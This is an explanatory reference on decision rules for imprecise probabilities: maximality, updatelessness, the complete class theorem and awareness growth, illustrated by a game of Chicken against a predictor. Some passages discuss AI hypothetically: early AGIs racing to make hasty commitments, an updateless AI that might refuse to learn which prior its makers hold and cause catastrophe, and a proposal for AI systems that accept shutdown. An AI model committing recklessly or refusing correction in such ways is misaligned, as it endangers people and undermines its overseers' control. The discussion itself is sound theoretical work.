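Some critics think the problem is maximality itself, and that a better rule would leave fewer policies for a selection rule to choose from. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published several essays making this argument, from a competition for responses to DiGiovanni's work on unawareness.

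One critic considers an agent who assigns a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 to the claim that an AI pause lowers existential risk. Supporting a pause is better at 0.65 and opposing it is better at 0.45, so maximality allows both. The critic objects that the rule makes no use of the fact that most of the interval lies above one half, even though the agent had a reason for placing it there. Switching to E-admissibility wouldn't help, because the two rules agree when there are two options.

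Another critic objects that, under maximality, a single distribution can stop an option from being ruled out. Suppose the expected effect of an act could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing the lifelong torture of a whole group. Maximality permits doing nothing, because the low end of that range is slightly worse than doing nothing. Slight evidence that moved the low end just above zero would rule out doing nothing. The critic finds it implausible that such weak evidence should matter so much when far stronger evidence makes no difference, especially since the ends of the range are vague.

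This critic would let comparisons come in degrees. If M is the midpoint of an option's range of expected utilities and h is half the width of the range, one formula for the degree to which A is preferable to B is

(M_A − M_B) / (h_A + h_B)

unless one option is better under every distribution, in which case it is fully preferable. For Alice, swerving is preferable to always daring to degree (−1 + 1.75)/(0 + 1.25) = 0.6. The critic offers the formula as an illustration and defends the general idea of degrees more firmly.

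One of the competition's judges objected that adding the same background prospect to both options can reverse the formula's ranking. In the judge's example, A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. Their ranges run from −1 to 1 and from −2 to 0, so the formula favours A. Adding a prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options swaps the ranges, so the formula then favours B. The judge suggests that this may be acceptable, because the comparison concerns the total the agent can expect and not only the difference between the options. That is hard to accept in a rule for whole policies, which always come with a large background.

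Another commenter defended maximality based on how the credal set is formed. They argued that if one distribution is more plausible than another, the agent should drop the less plausible one. It can't rank the distributions that remain, so nothing in the set gives it a reason to count them or to treat some as outliers. The critic replied that we can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and it would be surprising if we could distinguish only two grades of plausibility.

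If Alice finds p = 0.05 much less credible than p = 0.2, her credal set omits this belief, which she could represent with a narrower set or with weights. If she can't tell which is more credible, counting distributions adds information she doesn't have.

A third essay more modestly proposes ignoring a small margin at the edges of the credal set. Its author concedes that the size of the margin is arbitrary, and that many comparisons about the far future would stay indeterminate because the disagreement extends to the core of the set. The proposal wouldn't help Alice much either, since she would have to cut off a fifth of her interval to remove every point that favours daring.

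DiGiovanni partly sympathizes with the criticism of maximality, but he expects the indeterminacy to return under an approach that uses degrees. When he weighs everything an action might lead to, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end. The advocate of degrees answered that fewer comparisons would be indeterminate than under maximality. That may be true, but the remaining comparisons would still be indeterminate.

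### When a second criterion pulls the other way

Some people who accept maximality would choose among the policies it permits by using another kind of consideration, such as honesty or duties to people nearby. Lukas objected to this in the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*. Suppose a second criterion ranks silence first, always saying "good" second and following the evidence third. Maximality excludes silence, because following the evidence is better under every distribution. The second criterion then selects always saying "good" from the remaining two policies. But that criterion ranks silence above always saying "good", and maximality doesn't rank either of those two policies above the other.

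The general pattern has three options, A, B and C. A is better than B under every distribution, and both are incomparable with C. The second criterion ranks B over C over A. The agent rules out B because A is better, then uses the second criterion to choose C over A. If A hadn't been available, it would have chosen B. Lukas thought that a rational agent wouldn't behave like this, and counted it against combining imprecise credences with maximality.

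DiGiovanni replied that he and his co-author had in mind only cases where maximality also permits every option the second criterion permits. Here the second criterion ranks B highest, but maximality rules B out. He wasn't sure what to do in such cases, but he asked what would be less strange than choosing C. B is worse than A under every distribution, and the second criterion ranks A lowest.

His restriction covers several of the rules Alice considered. If A is better than B under every distribution in a closed credal set, A has the higher minimum value, the smaller regret, the higher Hurwicz score and the higher value at the midpoint, so none of these rules could rank B above A. Lukas's objection therefore applies mainly to criteria from outside the expected utility calculation. Even under those criteria, an updateless agent with one fixed list of policies never faces the shorter list from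 which it would have chosen B. It still has to explain why A's presence should matter, but it doesn't lose anything by acting on the rule.

### Can the agent choose the rule by its own standards?

The LessWrong essay *how to not do decision theory backwards* argues against choosing a rule by checking which one gives sensible answers in examples like these. It argues that an intuition that one should choose some act is only a claim that there are decisive reasons for it, not a further reason. On this view, Alice can't support Γ-maximin by pointing out that it makes her swerve, and the torture case wouldn't refute maximality unless the critic could name the reasons behind the verdict.

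Pettigrew also wants to avoid relying on intuitions. He proposes asking whether a decision theory permits an agent to use that theory. If it doesn't, he thinks it can't be correct, because using a correct account of rationality could never be irrational.

*Choosing from a point of view* illustrates the test with a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, offered at an unknown price. Suppose every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and her chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8. E-admissibility and maximality let the agent buy or refuse at any price between £2 and £8. If it tosses a fair coin at each of these prices, it buys half the time and pays £5 on average. If it instead acts on the midpoint probability, 0.5, it buys only below £5. Between £2 and £8, it then buys just as often but pays £3.50 on average. This saves an average of £0.45 per offer, so using the midpoint is better than tossing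 a coin under every distribution.

In 2023 Pettigrew concluded that, of the rules for imprecise beliefs he tested, only the midpoint rule always recommends itself. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) conclude more mildly in *Choosing How to Choose* that popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to coordinate its picks across possible decision problems, as an expected utility maximiser would. Randomising among the permissible options is often impermissible. These results give the agent a reason to settle on one distribution, but not on any particular one. For example, an agent that acts on a 0.3 chance of Paolini winning does better than one that acts on 0.5 if her true chance is below 0.4, and worse if it is above 0.4.

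Γ-maximin can fail the test. With the bookmaker's coin, an agent using the rule favours accepting bets before the toss but refuses them afterwards. An updateless agent avoids this failure because it applies the rule only once, to whole policies that cover every decision problem it might face.

For such an agent, though, the test no longer narrows the choice much. If Alice needs a rule only to choose her policy, the rule is worth as much as the policy it selects. Γ-maximin recommends itself, since swerving has a lowest value of −1 and always daring has −3. Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.1 also recommends itself, since always daring scores −0.75 and swerving −1. Γ-maximin is therefore worth −1 and Hurwicz's rule −10p, so both are permissible if she compares them by maximality. These are the same values she had to compare when choosing between the policies, and adding a rule for choosing among rules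 would not change them.

The agent's attitudes could still give her a reason to settle on one rule. If she cares more about a guaranteed level of expected utility than about missed opportunities, Γ-maximin suits her better than minimax regret. If she has no such attitude, she can only pick a rule arbitrarily, much as she could have picked a policy.

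## Once committed, does the agent differ from one with a precise prior?

Suppose Alice picks "always dare", writes it down and keeps to it. Her credal set still contains every p from 0.05 to 0.30, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy. Beth has the same utility function but a precise prior of p = 0.07. She works out that always daring is best, so she dares too. Nobody could tell the two apart by what they do, even by replaying the game with both types of predictor. (Figures without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

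The same goes for any E-admissible policy, because it is best under some distribution in the credal set. A precise updateless agent with that distribution as its prior could follow the same policy in every situation, so it is hard to see what difference the rest of the credal set makes.

### Finding a prior to fit a policy

Maximality allows some policies that are best under no distribution in the set, so an agent that uses it might seem less like a precise one. The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, leaves little room for this. Call a policy dominated if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Given certain conditions, every undominated policy maximises expected utility under some prior. (Statisticians call such policies "admissible", but unlike E-admissibility this has nothing to do with a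 credal set.)

A second decision for Alice illustrates the theorem. Before the predictor moves, she can pay 0.20 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the predictor is crazy. She can also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor foresees.

| Policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare, refuse the ticket | 0 | −10 | p is at most 0.10 |
| Swerve at a dare, refuse the ticket | −1 | −1 | p is from 0.10 to 0.20 |
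| Swerve at a dare, buy the ticket | −1.2 | −0.2 | p is at least 0.20 |
| Always dare, buy the ticket | −0.2 | −9.2 | Never |
| Dare with probability 0.85, otherwise swerve; refuse the ticket | −0.15 | −8.65 | p is exactly 0.10 (tied) |

No prior makes it best to both dare and buy the ticket, since daring is best only if p is low and buying only if p is high. The theorem therefore implies that another policy dominates this one. For example, refusing the ticket and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide whether to dare does better against both types.

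*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives an informal geometric argument for the theorem. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in each state. If the agent can mix policies, the points fill a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the edge of this shape, and a straight line can be drawn through it with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the states, and these weights are the prior. For Alice, the line through the first two policies in the table gives the crazy type a weight of 0.10.

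This argument is enough when there are finitely many states, but the theorem needs further assumptions when there are infinitely many. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* requires the set of states to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), each policy's expected loss to vary continuously with the state, and the set of achievable losses to include its lower edge. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald's own result also assumed a compact set of parameters. Under the broader assumptions in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), an undominated policy may only be a limit of policies that are each best under some prior, so it need not be best under any single prior itself. The geometric argument also needs a mixture of policies to be worth the average of its parts, which can fail if a predictor responds to the odds of Alice's coin.

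The theorem puts few constraints on what anyone believes. If Alice narrowed p to between 0.15 and 0.30, daring would be a bad choice given her beliefs, but it would still be undominated, because no other policy does as well against the normal type. Daring would fit a prior of p = 0.05, which she would have ruled out.

An agent also doesn't have to use the prior that fits its policy. Without the ticket, Alice dares with probability 1/5 under minimax regret. Only p = 0.10 fits this policy, but a precise agent with that prior would be indifferent among daring, swerving and every mixture of the two, so it would have no reason to choose 1/5. If swerving earned a bonus of 0.01, that agent would swerve for certain, while Alice would only lower her probability of daring from 0.2 to 0.196.

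Clifton and DiGiovanni make the general point in *Winning isn't enough*. Dominance arguments show that an agent is disposed to follow dominated strategies if no prior and utility function could model its behaviour. They don't show that the agent must write down a prior and optimise, and they don't favour one prior over another. Someone might still prefer to optimise with an explicit prior because it is the simplest way to avoid dominated strategies, but others may give simplicity a different weight.

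The distinction also matters for an argument that the forum writer EJT sets out about advanced AI systems. They will not pursue dominated strategies, the argument goes, so people will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. Even if this is right, the systems might still have imprecise beliefs.

### Must the fitting prior lie in the credal set?

In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, Lukas proposed that the beliefs under which someone's whole policy is optimal should lie within their credal set, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. He wasn't sure whether this follows from Dynamic Strong Maximality or would have to be an extra requirement. His proposal amounts to requiring whole policies to be E-admissible, so anyone who accepts only maximality would have to add it.

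Lukas considered someone who thinks they are clueless about the long-run effects of their actions. This person might work on animal welfare, look after friends and family, or do research on cluelessness. Lukas tried to picture this life as a policy, including how the person would react to anything they might learn. They might change their plans completely after learning how people slaughter shrimp, but not at all after learning something that seems highly relevant to the long-run effects of their actions. Lukas doubted that any reasonable beliefs would make such a policy best for total welfare.

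DiGiovanni rejected the requirement. In his view, the prior that fits a policy is only a mathematical device for describing behaviour, whereas a credal set contains distributions that would be reasonable to hold as beliefs. His *Should you go with your best guess?* asks the wider question of whether rationality requires determinate beliefs, or acting as if one had them. In a comment, he notes that the estimate someone would give if forced to answer needn't be what they believe.

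Lukas replied with an argument from betting. People should give some probability to being asked to bet on any given question. To avoid a dominated policy, they need to settle in advance the odds at which they would bet. If a prior P fits their whole policy, those odds must be P's. Since betting is only permissible at odds inside the credal set, P must be in the set.

The chance of being asked to bet can be tiny, because the agent can compare two policies that differ only in that bet. The subject of the bet matters more than this chance. Nobody can settle a bet on total welfare in the far future, and Lukas conceded that some questions are hard to verify even afterwards. He thought it was enough that a person might become convinced they were really betting, and he thought indirect bets would count too. But an indirect bet has other long-run effects, and a person who is clueless about those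 effects can't easily separate the bet from them.

His claim about P's odds holds if the payoffs follow a proper scoring rule, under which anyone who maximises their expected payoff states their actual probability. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). If P fits the policy, the agent's answers must be P's probabilities. But this describes only the agent's answers, which it might have reached some other way.

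The last step is the weakest, because odds that are permissible one question at a time may not all come from a single distribution in the set. Suppose every distribution gives X and Y the same probability, somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Answers of 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y are both within that range, but no distribution in the set assigns both probabilities. An agent that compares whole policies can avoid this particular mismatch, since answering 0.5 to both questions lowers the expected total penalty by 0.18 under every distribution.

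DiGiovanni's objection concerns a single question. Suppose someone's credence in X is 0.2 to 0.49 or 0.51 to 0.7. He thinks they may bet at 0.5, though 0.5 isn't in the set. Under the squared penalty, maximality also permits this, because an answer that beat 0.5 under every distribution would have to be closer than 0.5 is to both 0.49 and 0.51, which is impossible. But E-admissibility forbids 0.5, because the best answer under each distribution in the set is that distribution's own probability, which is never 0.5. The example therefore won't persuade someone who, like Levi, thinks a choice must be best under at least one distribution the agent hasn't ruled out.

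DiGiovanni suggested a weaker version of Lukas's claim, in which one may bet only at odds in the convex hull of the set, meaning the set plus all weighted averages of its members. The result about mixing extends this to whole policies. If the agent can mix and the set is closed, any policy that maximality allows is best under some distribution in the hull. Lukas and DiGiovanni could both accept that but would still disagree about whether an average of reasonable beliefs is itself reasonable.

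### Is an average of beliefs a belief?

DiGiovanni said he knew of no argument that credal sets should be convex, but there is at least a case for it. Someone who can't decide how far to favour one distribution over another can hardly rule out every average of the two. His own example is a little strange in this respect, because it's hard to think of evidence that would rule out 0.5 but leave both 0.49 and 0.51 reasonable. Knowing that a coin is biased, but not which way, rules out a 0.5 *chance* of heads but not a 0.5 credence, which many people would have.

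His second defence was that, if convexity is required, one can start with the distributions that seem reasonable and add whatever averages are missing, without regarding them as reasonable. He applied this to work on shrimp welfare. Some distributions in the set imply that the work has large long-run benefits, and others imply large long-run harm. A distribution under which the long-run effects are negligible, even given further weak evidence, would lie in the convex hull and could fit the policy.

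Lukas's friend shows how this can happen. Suppose two of the distributions disagree about how likely Lukas is to find something positive.

| | Chance of a positive finding | Value of $1,000 after a positive finding | Value of $1,000 after a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second distribution | 0.6 | −4 | −6 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both distributions make the donation worth 2 more after a positive finding than after a negative one. In the average, 0.4 × 6 cancels 0.6 × (−4), and 0.6 × 4 cancels 0.4 × (−6), so the donation is worth nothing whatever Lukas finds, and saying nothing is as good as any other policy. This supports DiGiovanni, because the research is irrelevant under the average that fits the policy but informative under both of the distributions it came from, so an agent could easily find both distributions reasonable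 and their average absurd.

But the cancellation depends on disagreement about the odds. If every distribution makes the two findings equally likely, every average keeps the difference of 2, and constant silence is never best. Lukas had wondered whether there are so many more reasonable credences than policies that every policy might fit some credence. In this case, having more credences isn't enough by itself. Silence would still be excluded if the range of values for the donation were a thousand times wider, but a modest disagreement about the odds can allow it.

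A prior that fits a whole life is harder to find than one that fits a single piece of advice, because one average of the set's distributions has to cancel the long-run effects of every option after every piece of evidence. That would be possible if each distribution had a mirror image in the set, with the same evidence equally likely and all the long-run effects reversed. DiGiovanni can't easily assume this symmetry, because he argues elsewhere that people's reasons for thinking an act good for the far future differ in kind from their reasons for thinking it bad. He has shown that a prior that fits a life needn't be a belief, but not that the hull contains one for the life Lukas describes.

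It might be defensible even without one, if the person also cares about things other than total welfare. In a comment on *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, a judge of the competition on DiGiovanni's work considers the view that the most choiceworthy acts are those uniquely best under some distribution. The judge thinks it would be odd for concern for total welfare to dominate other moral views when the distributions disagree so much about what it recommends.

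### Does planning complete the agent's preferences?

Petersen approaches the question through incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with such preferences pursue dominated strategies, and Wentworth retracts his earlier view that there need be nothing wrong with an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Petersen replies that agents can avoid dominated strategies by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. He then asks whether following the rule leads an agent to act as if its preferences were complete. The answer matters to Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being switched off, because the proposal relies on incomplete preferences.

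In a part of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, the two argue that trammelling, the shrinking of the permissible options through repeated choice, doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but both destinations were permissible when it started. Its later steps only carry out a plan it picked arbitrarily.

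This argument doesn't cover an agent that discovers choices it hadn't conceived of. For such agents Petersen adds a condition to the rule, forbidding an option if the agent knew it could have had something better earlier. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. An agent passes up A+ for B, then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. It must refuse, even though A and B are incomparable, because it could have had A+. Petersen proves limits on how far this can go, all for cases without chance events:

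- If the new choices bring no new outcomes, the agent's picks stay as arbitrary as before.
- If preferences are transitive, the agent can still pick arbitrarily among outcomes that are incomparable with one another, provided that no outcome is better than any of them.
- If comparability is transitive too, outcomes fall into classes whose members are comparable only with one another. At least as many outcomes as there are classes stay open to arbitrary choice.

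Petersen acknowledges that his treatment of known choices is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and that he left out unforeseen choices in settings with chance events. He also works with precise beliefs throughout, so his results don't automatically apply to a credal set. In particular, his result about classes doesn't apply to Alice, because it assumes that comparability is transitive and hers isn't. Swerving and always daring are each better than a certain loss of 5 under every distribution in her set, so both are comparable with that loss, but they aren't comparable with each other.

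One commenter complained that Petersen "frontloads" the trammelling, because even though the agent could have picked another plan, it would still act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that choices don't reveal preferences so easily. An agent that takes B when offered A, A+ and B might take A+ if it got the same offer again, so its first choice doesn't show that it prefers B.

An updateless agent's policy, though, already covers the second offer. Suppose Alice will play two predictors, each with the same probability p of being crazy, and swerving earns a bonus of 0.1 in the first game only. If she considers each game separately, she may dare or swerve in either. But a policy of daring in the first game and swerving in the second is worth −10p − 1, while the reverse is worth −10p − 0.9. The reverse is better under every distribution, so she isn't permitted to choose the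 first policy. The more choices a policy covers, the more such comparisons constrain it at time 0. The commenter correctly describes how an agent with an E-admissible policy behaves, but as Petersen says, the agent could have picked a different policy without changing its beliefs.

### What still sets Alice apart

Unlike Alice, Beth has a reason to dare rather than swerve. This difference also matters for predicting what they will choose. Ten agents with Beth's prior will all dare, but among ten with Alice's credal set, some may dare and others swerve unless they share a selection rule.

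If Alice uses maximality and can't mix, she is permitted to dare and buy the ticket for 0.20. Daring without the ticket is worse than this at p = 0.30, and both policies that swerve are worse at p = 0.05. But no precise prior makes daring and buying the ticket optimal, so an observer who saw her do both would know that she wasn't maximising expected utility under one. DiGiovanni's gap doesn't produce behaviour like this. A person who bets at 0.5 acts just like someone with a precise credence of 0.5, even though they reject that credence.

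Committing might also change what the agent believes, though an updateless agent doesn't need it to. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a summary of Elga's argument, describes an option he calls NARROW, on which acting narrows the agent's probability interval. An agent that refuses the first of his two bets might narrow its probability for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would dispose it to accept the second. If Alice did this, picking "always dare" would narrow her interval for p to between 0.05 and 0.10, although she has learned nothing about the predictor.

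The credal set matters again if the agent reconsiders its prior. Suppose a new consideration leads Alice and Beth each to raise p by a fifth. Beth's prior becomes 0.084, and daring is still her only best policy. Alice's set now runs from 0.06 to 0.36, so if she re-evaluates the policies, both rules permit her to swerve.

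## What happens when the agent thinks of something new after committing?

The consideration that led Alice and Beth to raise p concerned a possibility they already had in mind. An agent can also conceive of something for the first time, as a player does on discovering a rule halfway through a board game. Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth. It is awkward for an updateless agent, which chose its policy from a prior that had no place for the new possibility. They propose two designs for such agents, both with precise priors. (What follows about credal sets, and any figure without a named source, is analysis made for this reference.)

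### Committing in a hurry

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver hasn't done so yet, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences often face this kind of incentive. Such an agent doesn't care whether its options result from someone's malicious behaviour in the past, so others can gain by shaping those options early. It has reason to think carefully before committing, but also to commit before anyone else does. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to be first to make agents commit too soon, while they still know little, and the results can be disastrous. He worries that people may be setting up such a race by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and letting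 it modify itself.

Updatelessness gives an agent an advantage in these races, because others can't change its policy just by moving first. Macé and colleagues fear that this advantage will tempt early AGIs to hastily become updateless in a form that mishandles awareness growth.

People disagree about whether advanced AI would fall into such races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it had committed itself. In April 2025 the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution stops the overlap from escalating into disaster.

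### Two ways to be open-minded

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and never changes its plan, which is bad if its prior left out something important. The plan can also fail to guide the agent, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could then follow the closest policy that is still possible, or be open-minded in only those cases.

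An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0. This differs from conditioning on evidence, which can only shift probability among possibilities the agent has already conceived of. In the first of the two designs, which this section calls the best-policy design, the agent then switches to the policy that is optimal from the perspective of time 0 under the new prior, considering only policies that match what it has already done.

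In their example, Alice starts out aware only of the normal predictor, which foresees her policy and responds to it. She plans always to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. It dares, and now it occurs to her that it may be crazy and dare whatever she does. (She might have wondered instead whether her senses were deceiving her, but the example sets this aside.)

Alice's policy has to cover three situations: the predictor swerves, it dares and she hasn't thought of the crazy type, or it dares and she has. The normal predictor foresees what she would do in each, including how she would act on an idea she hasn't had yet. The two policies that matter are daring in all three situations and "backing down", which means daring in the first two and swerving in the third.

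If Alice's policy is always to dare, the normal predictor swerves, and she gets 0 and never thinks of the crazy type. If her policy is to back down, the normal predictor dares, knowing that this will make her think of the crazy type and swerve, and she gets −1. From time 0, the two policies are worth −10p and −1, as when she knew of both types from the start. The best-policy design has her back down if her revised p is above 0.10 and dare, as a closed-minded agent would, if it is below.

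When Alice backs down, the normal predictor has used her open-mindedness against her. Macé and colleagues define an agent as exploitable through awareness growth if its way of choosing policies allows the following, for some priors and some type of adversary:

1. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against that type of adversary, the policies the agent now considers optimal are worth strictly less than the policies it considered optimal before, with both valued from its new state of awareness.

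Alice meets both conditions if her revised p is above 0.10. The normal predictor's best policy is to dare, which makes her aware of the crazy type. Against the normal predictor, backing down is worth −1 and always daring is worth 0.

The second design, called the unexploitable design here, allows whatever the best-policy design allows, unless the change of policy would make the agent exploitable. In that case, only the policies that were acceptable before the agent's awareness grew remain acceptable, so Alice keeps daring.

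Macé and colleagues prefer the best-policy design. They argue that if Alice endorses her revised prior and won't accept a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that others can sometimes exploit her. The design also gives the "exploited" Alice the same outcome as a fully aware Alice, so she does worse only than an Alice whose ignorance happened to make her look tough. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start and put p above 0.10, she would have chosen to swerve at a dare, and normal predictors would have dared.

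### Where would a single revised prior come from?

Under the best-policy design, the agent follows "the optimal policy", which assumes that there is one. Since Macé and colleagues leave open how to set priors, their design works as stated only if the agent's own method produces a prior under which one policy is best.

Reverse Bayesianism, a method from the philosophical literature, requires an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same. It doesn't specify how much probability the new possibility should get. Alice had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so there are no ratios to preserve and p could be anything.

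In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) rejects reverse Bayesianism, partly because of an example from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you give "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires those two probabilities to stay equal, so you can't give any probability to the other tenant being the singer, which is absurd.

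Pettigrew then takes six arguments for conditioning on evidence and asks what each implies about awareness growth. Some put no constraint on the new probabilities, and others support keeping every old probability. Keeping them would leave Alice certain that the predictor is normal, so she would go on daring like a closed-minded agent. But he thinks these arguments apply to an agent only while its old prior has authority for it. Roughly, a prior tends to lose this authority when the agent realises that it would have started with different probabilities had it known of the new possibility. This idea is very close to the one behind open-minded priors. It explains why Alice should give up her old prior but doesn't supply a new one. Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs much less than evidence does.

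One response is that several precise priors are each rational, and Alice may adopt any of them. Another is that she should have had a credal set. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, supports imprecise beliefs on the ground that rational beliefs shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a situation. Alice's beliefs would depend on such differences if she gave each type of predictor equal probability. With two types, p is 1/2, but if she splits the crazy type into predictors that enjoy crashing and predictors that dare by mistake, p rises to 2/3. On a view like Bradley's, a credal set can be the uniquely correct answer to what Alice should have believed at time 0.

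It may be hard to say how wide this set should be. *Should you go with your best guess?* notes that the right degree of imprecision is especially unclear when people extrapolate to novel domains, and a type of counterpart that Alice has only just thought of is very novel. She also has to keep her evidence out of the estimate. She thought of the crazy type because she saw a dare, and that dare is strong evidence of a crazy predictor. If it makes 0.30 feel more reasonable than 0.05, she is partly updating, which an updateless agent isn't supposed to do.

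### Three intervals

Suppose Alice's revised prior is a credal set in which p ranges over an interval. The natural way to adapt the best-policy design is to let her follow any policy that is permissible from time 0 under the new set. Maximality and E-admissibility agree here because she has only two policies to choose from and gains nothing by randomising.

| Interval for p | Always daring is worth | Backing down is worth | Best-policy design | Unexploitable design |
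|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.2 to −0.8 | −1 | Dare | Dare |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | −1.5 to −3 | −1 | Back down | Dare |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | −0.5 to −3 | −1 | Either | Dare |

When the whole interval lies below 0.10, thinking of the crazy type changes nothing. Daring is still better under every distribution, and both designs behave like a closed-minded agent.

When the whole interval lies above 0.10, the designs conflict just as they do with a precise prior. The unexploitable design requires a policy that is worse under every distribution in Alice's set, by 0.5 to 2. Macé and colleagues' preference for the best-policy design still applies.

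The interval from 0.05 to 0.30 straddles the threshold, so the objection to the unexploitable design no longer applies in this case. Some distributions in Alice's revised set favour daring, so it isn't worse than backing down by her own beliefs. She can therefore accept the best-policy design and still choose, from the permissible policies, one that doesn't reward others for making her aware of things. Unlike a rule that averages over the set, this rule doesn't need a value for p, because it depends only on how each policy does against the normal predictor, and those payoffs, 0 and −1, are the same whatever p is.

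Letting oneself be exploited is also harder to defend when the interval for p straddles 0.10. If the whole interval were above 0.10, Alice could say that her fully aware self would have chosen to swerve. But when it straddles 0.10, her fully aware self could have picked either policy. If she then backs down after the dare, she gives the predictor what it wanted without a reason of her own.

Against a crazy predictor, though, this rule does very badly. By always daring, Alice gains 1 against each normal predictor and loses 9 against each crazy one, where she gets −10 instead of −1. The rule is hard to accept because all the gains come in games where the predictor swerves and she never thinks of the crazy type. If she ever sees the predictor dare, she is about to crash. Because the rule ignores the worst case, it would also have her dare if the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.90, where the expected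 payoff of daring could be as low as −9. Someone mainly worried about crashes would choose Γ-maximin instead, which has Alice back down.

### Keeping the old pick or making a new one

Inertia, the rule of keeping a plan unless another is better under every distribution, also makes Alice dare when the interval straddles 0.10, since that was her plan. But it can differ from the rule of avoiding exploitation. If Alice had at first been aware only of crazy predictors, planned to swerve, and then thought of the normal type, she would keep swerving under inertia, but she could switch to daring under the rule of avoiding exploitation, because daring does better against the normal type than swerving does.

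Inertia is a problem because it makes a nominally open-minded agent behave like a closed-minded one. Alice revises her prior and judges the policies again from time 0, but she keeps her original plan. She would change it only if every p in the new set were above 0.10. The less she knows about a new possibility, the wider her interval is likely to be, and so the more firmly she sticks to a plan she made before thinking of it. Early AGIs would often be in this position, and Macé and colleagues proposed open-mindedness with them in mind.

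If Alice instead picks afresh whenever a new hypothesis occurs to her, other people can gain by suggesting hypotheses. Suppose the predictor can talk to her after it dares, and each new idea makes her pick again, with even odds, between daring and swerving. The predictor keeps talking until she picks swerving. If it has time for four picks, the chance that she dares every time is 1/16. With payoffs that mirror hers, its expected loss is 10/16, or about 0.63, if it dares and 1 if it swerves. So it dares, even if it can't foresee any single pick. The hypotheses needn't make the crazy type more likely. They could be about the colour of the predictor's car, as long as they make her pick again. An agent with a precise prior doesn't have this weakness, because it changes its policy only when given a reason that moves p past 0.10.

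Picking afresh can do harm even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. In the earlier example, a bookmaker tosses a coin and offers one bet on X after heads and the opposite bet after tails. Suppose the agent wrote down the policy of accepting only on heads. After heads, it thinks of something new that leaves its range for P(X) unchanged, but it picks again anyway. It picks the policy of accepting only on tails, so it refuses the bet. Had the coin landed tails, it would have thought of nothing new, followed its record and refused. The agent therefore refuses whichever bet it is offered, a policy that both decision rules exclude. A written record is supposed to prevent this, but it can't if the agent discards it in only one of the two situations.

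A deterministic selection rule avoids some of this because it always picks the same policy from the same credal set and list of policies, so an idle hypothesis about the car has no effect. A hypothesis that changes the credal set may still change the policy. An open-minded agent should want that, provided the change has something to do with which policy is better.

### Which prior does the agent endorse?

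Macé and colleagues had two kinds of revision in mind. As one of them explained in a comment under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an agent may revise its prior because it becomes aware of new possibilities, or because it has reflected on how to set priors. Abram Demski's argument in that essay is about the second kind.

Demski imagines that people know the correct human utility function and how to build an updateless AI that pursues it, and only have to choose the AI's prior. With a very broad prior, the AI would sacrifice utility for the sake of worlds nobody believes in. With a prior that contained too much knowledge, it might refuse trades that people would endorse. The natural choice is people's own prior, but they don't know exactly what that is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and only a superintelligent AI could work out which one represents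 their beliefs. Suppose also that an AI that stayed updateless with 50–50 uncertainty between the two would cause a catastrophe, as judged by P₁. People would then want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use that one from then on. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the AI, since we are still working out which beliefs we endorse. An updateless agent's prior may give it a reason to refuse to learn, but he denies that the prior's support makes the reason a good one.

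The commenter cousin_it doubted that this required departing from ordinary updatelessness, since the AI could adopt the policy of working out the answer and acting on it. Demski replied with an example in which an AI's makers are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and the AI doesn't know which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows.

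| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
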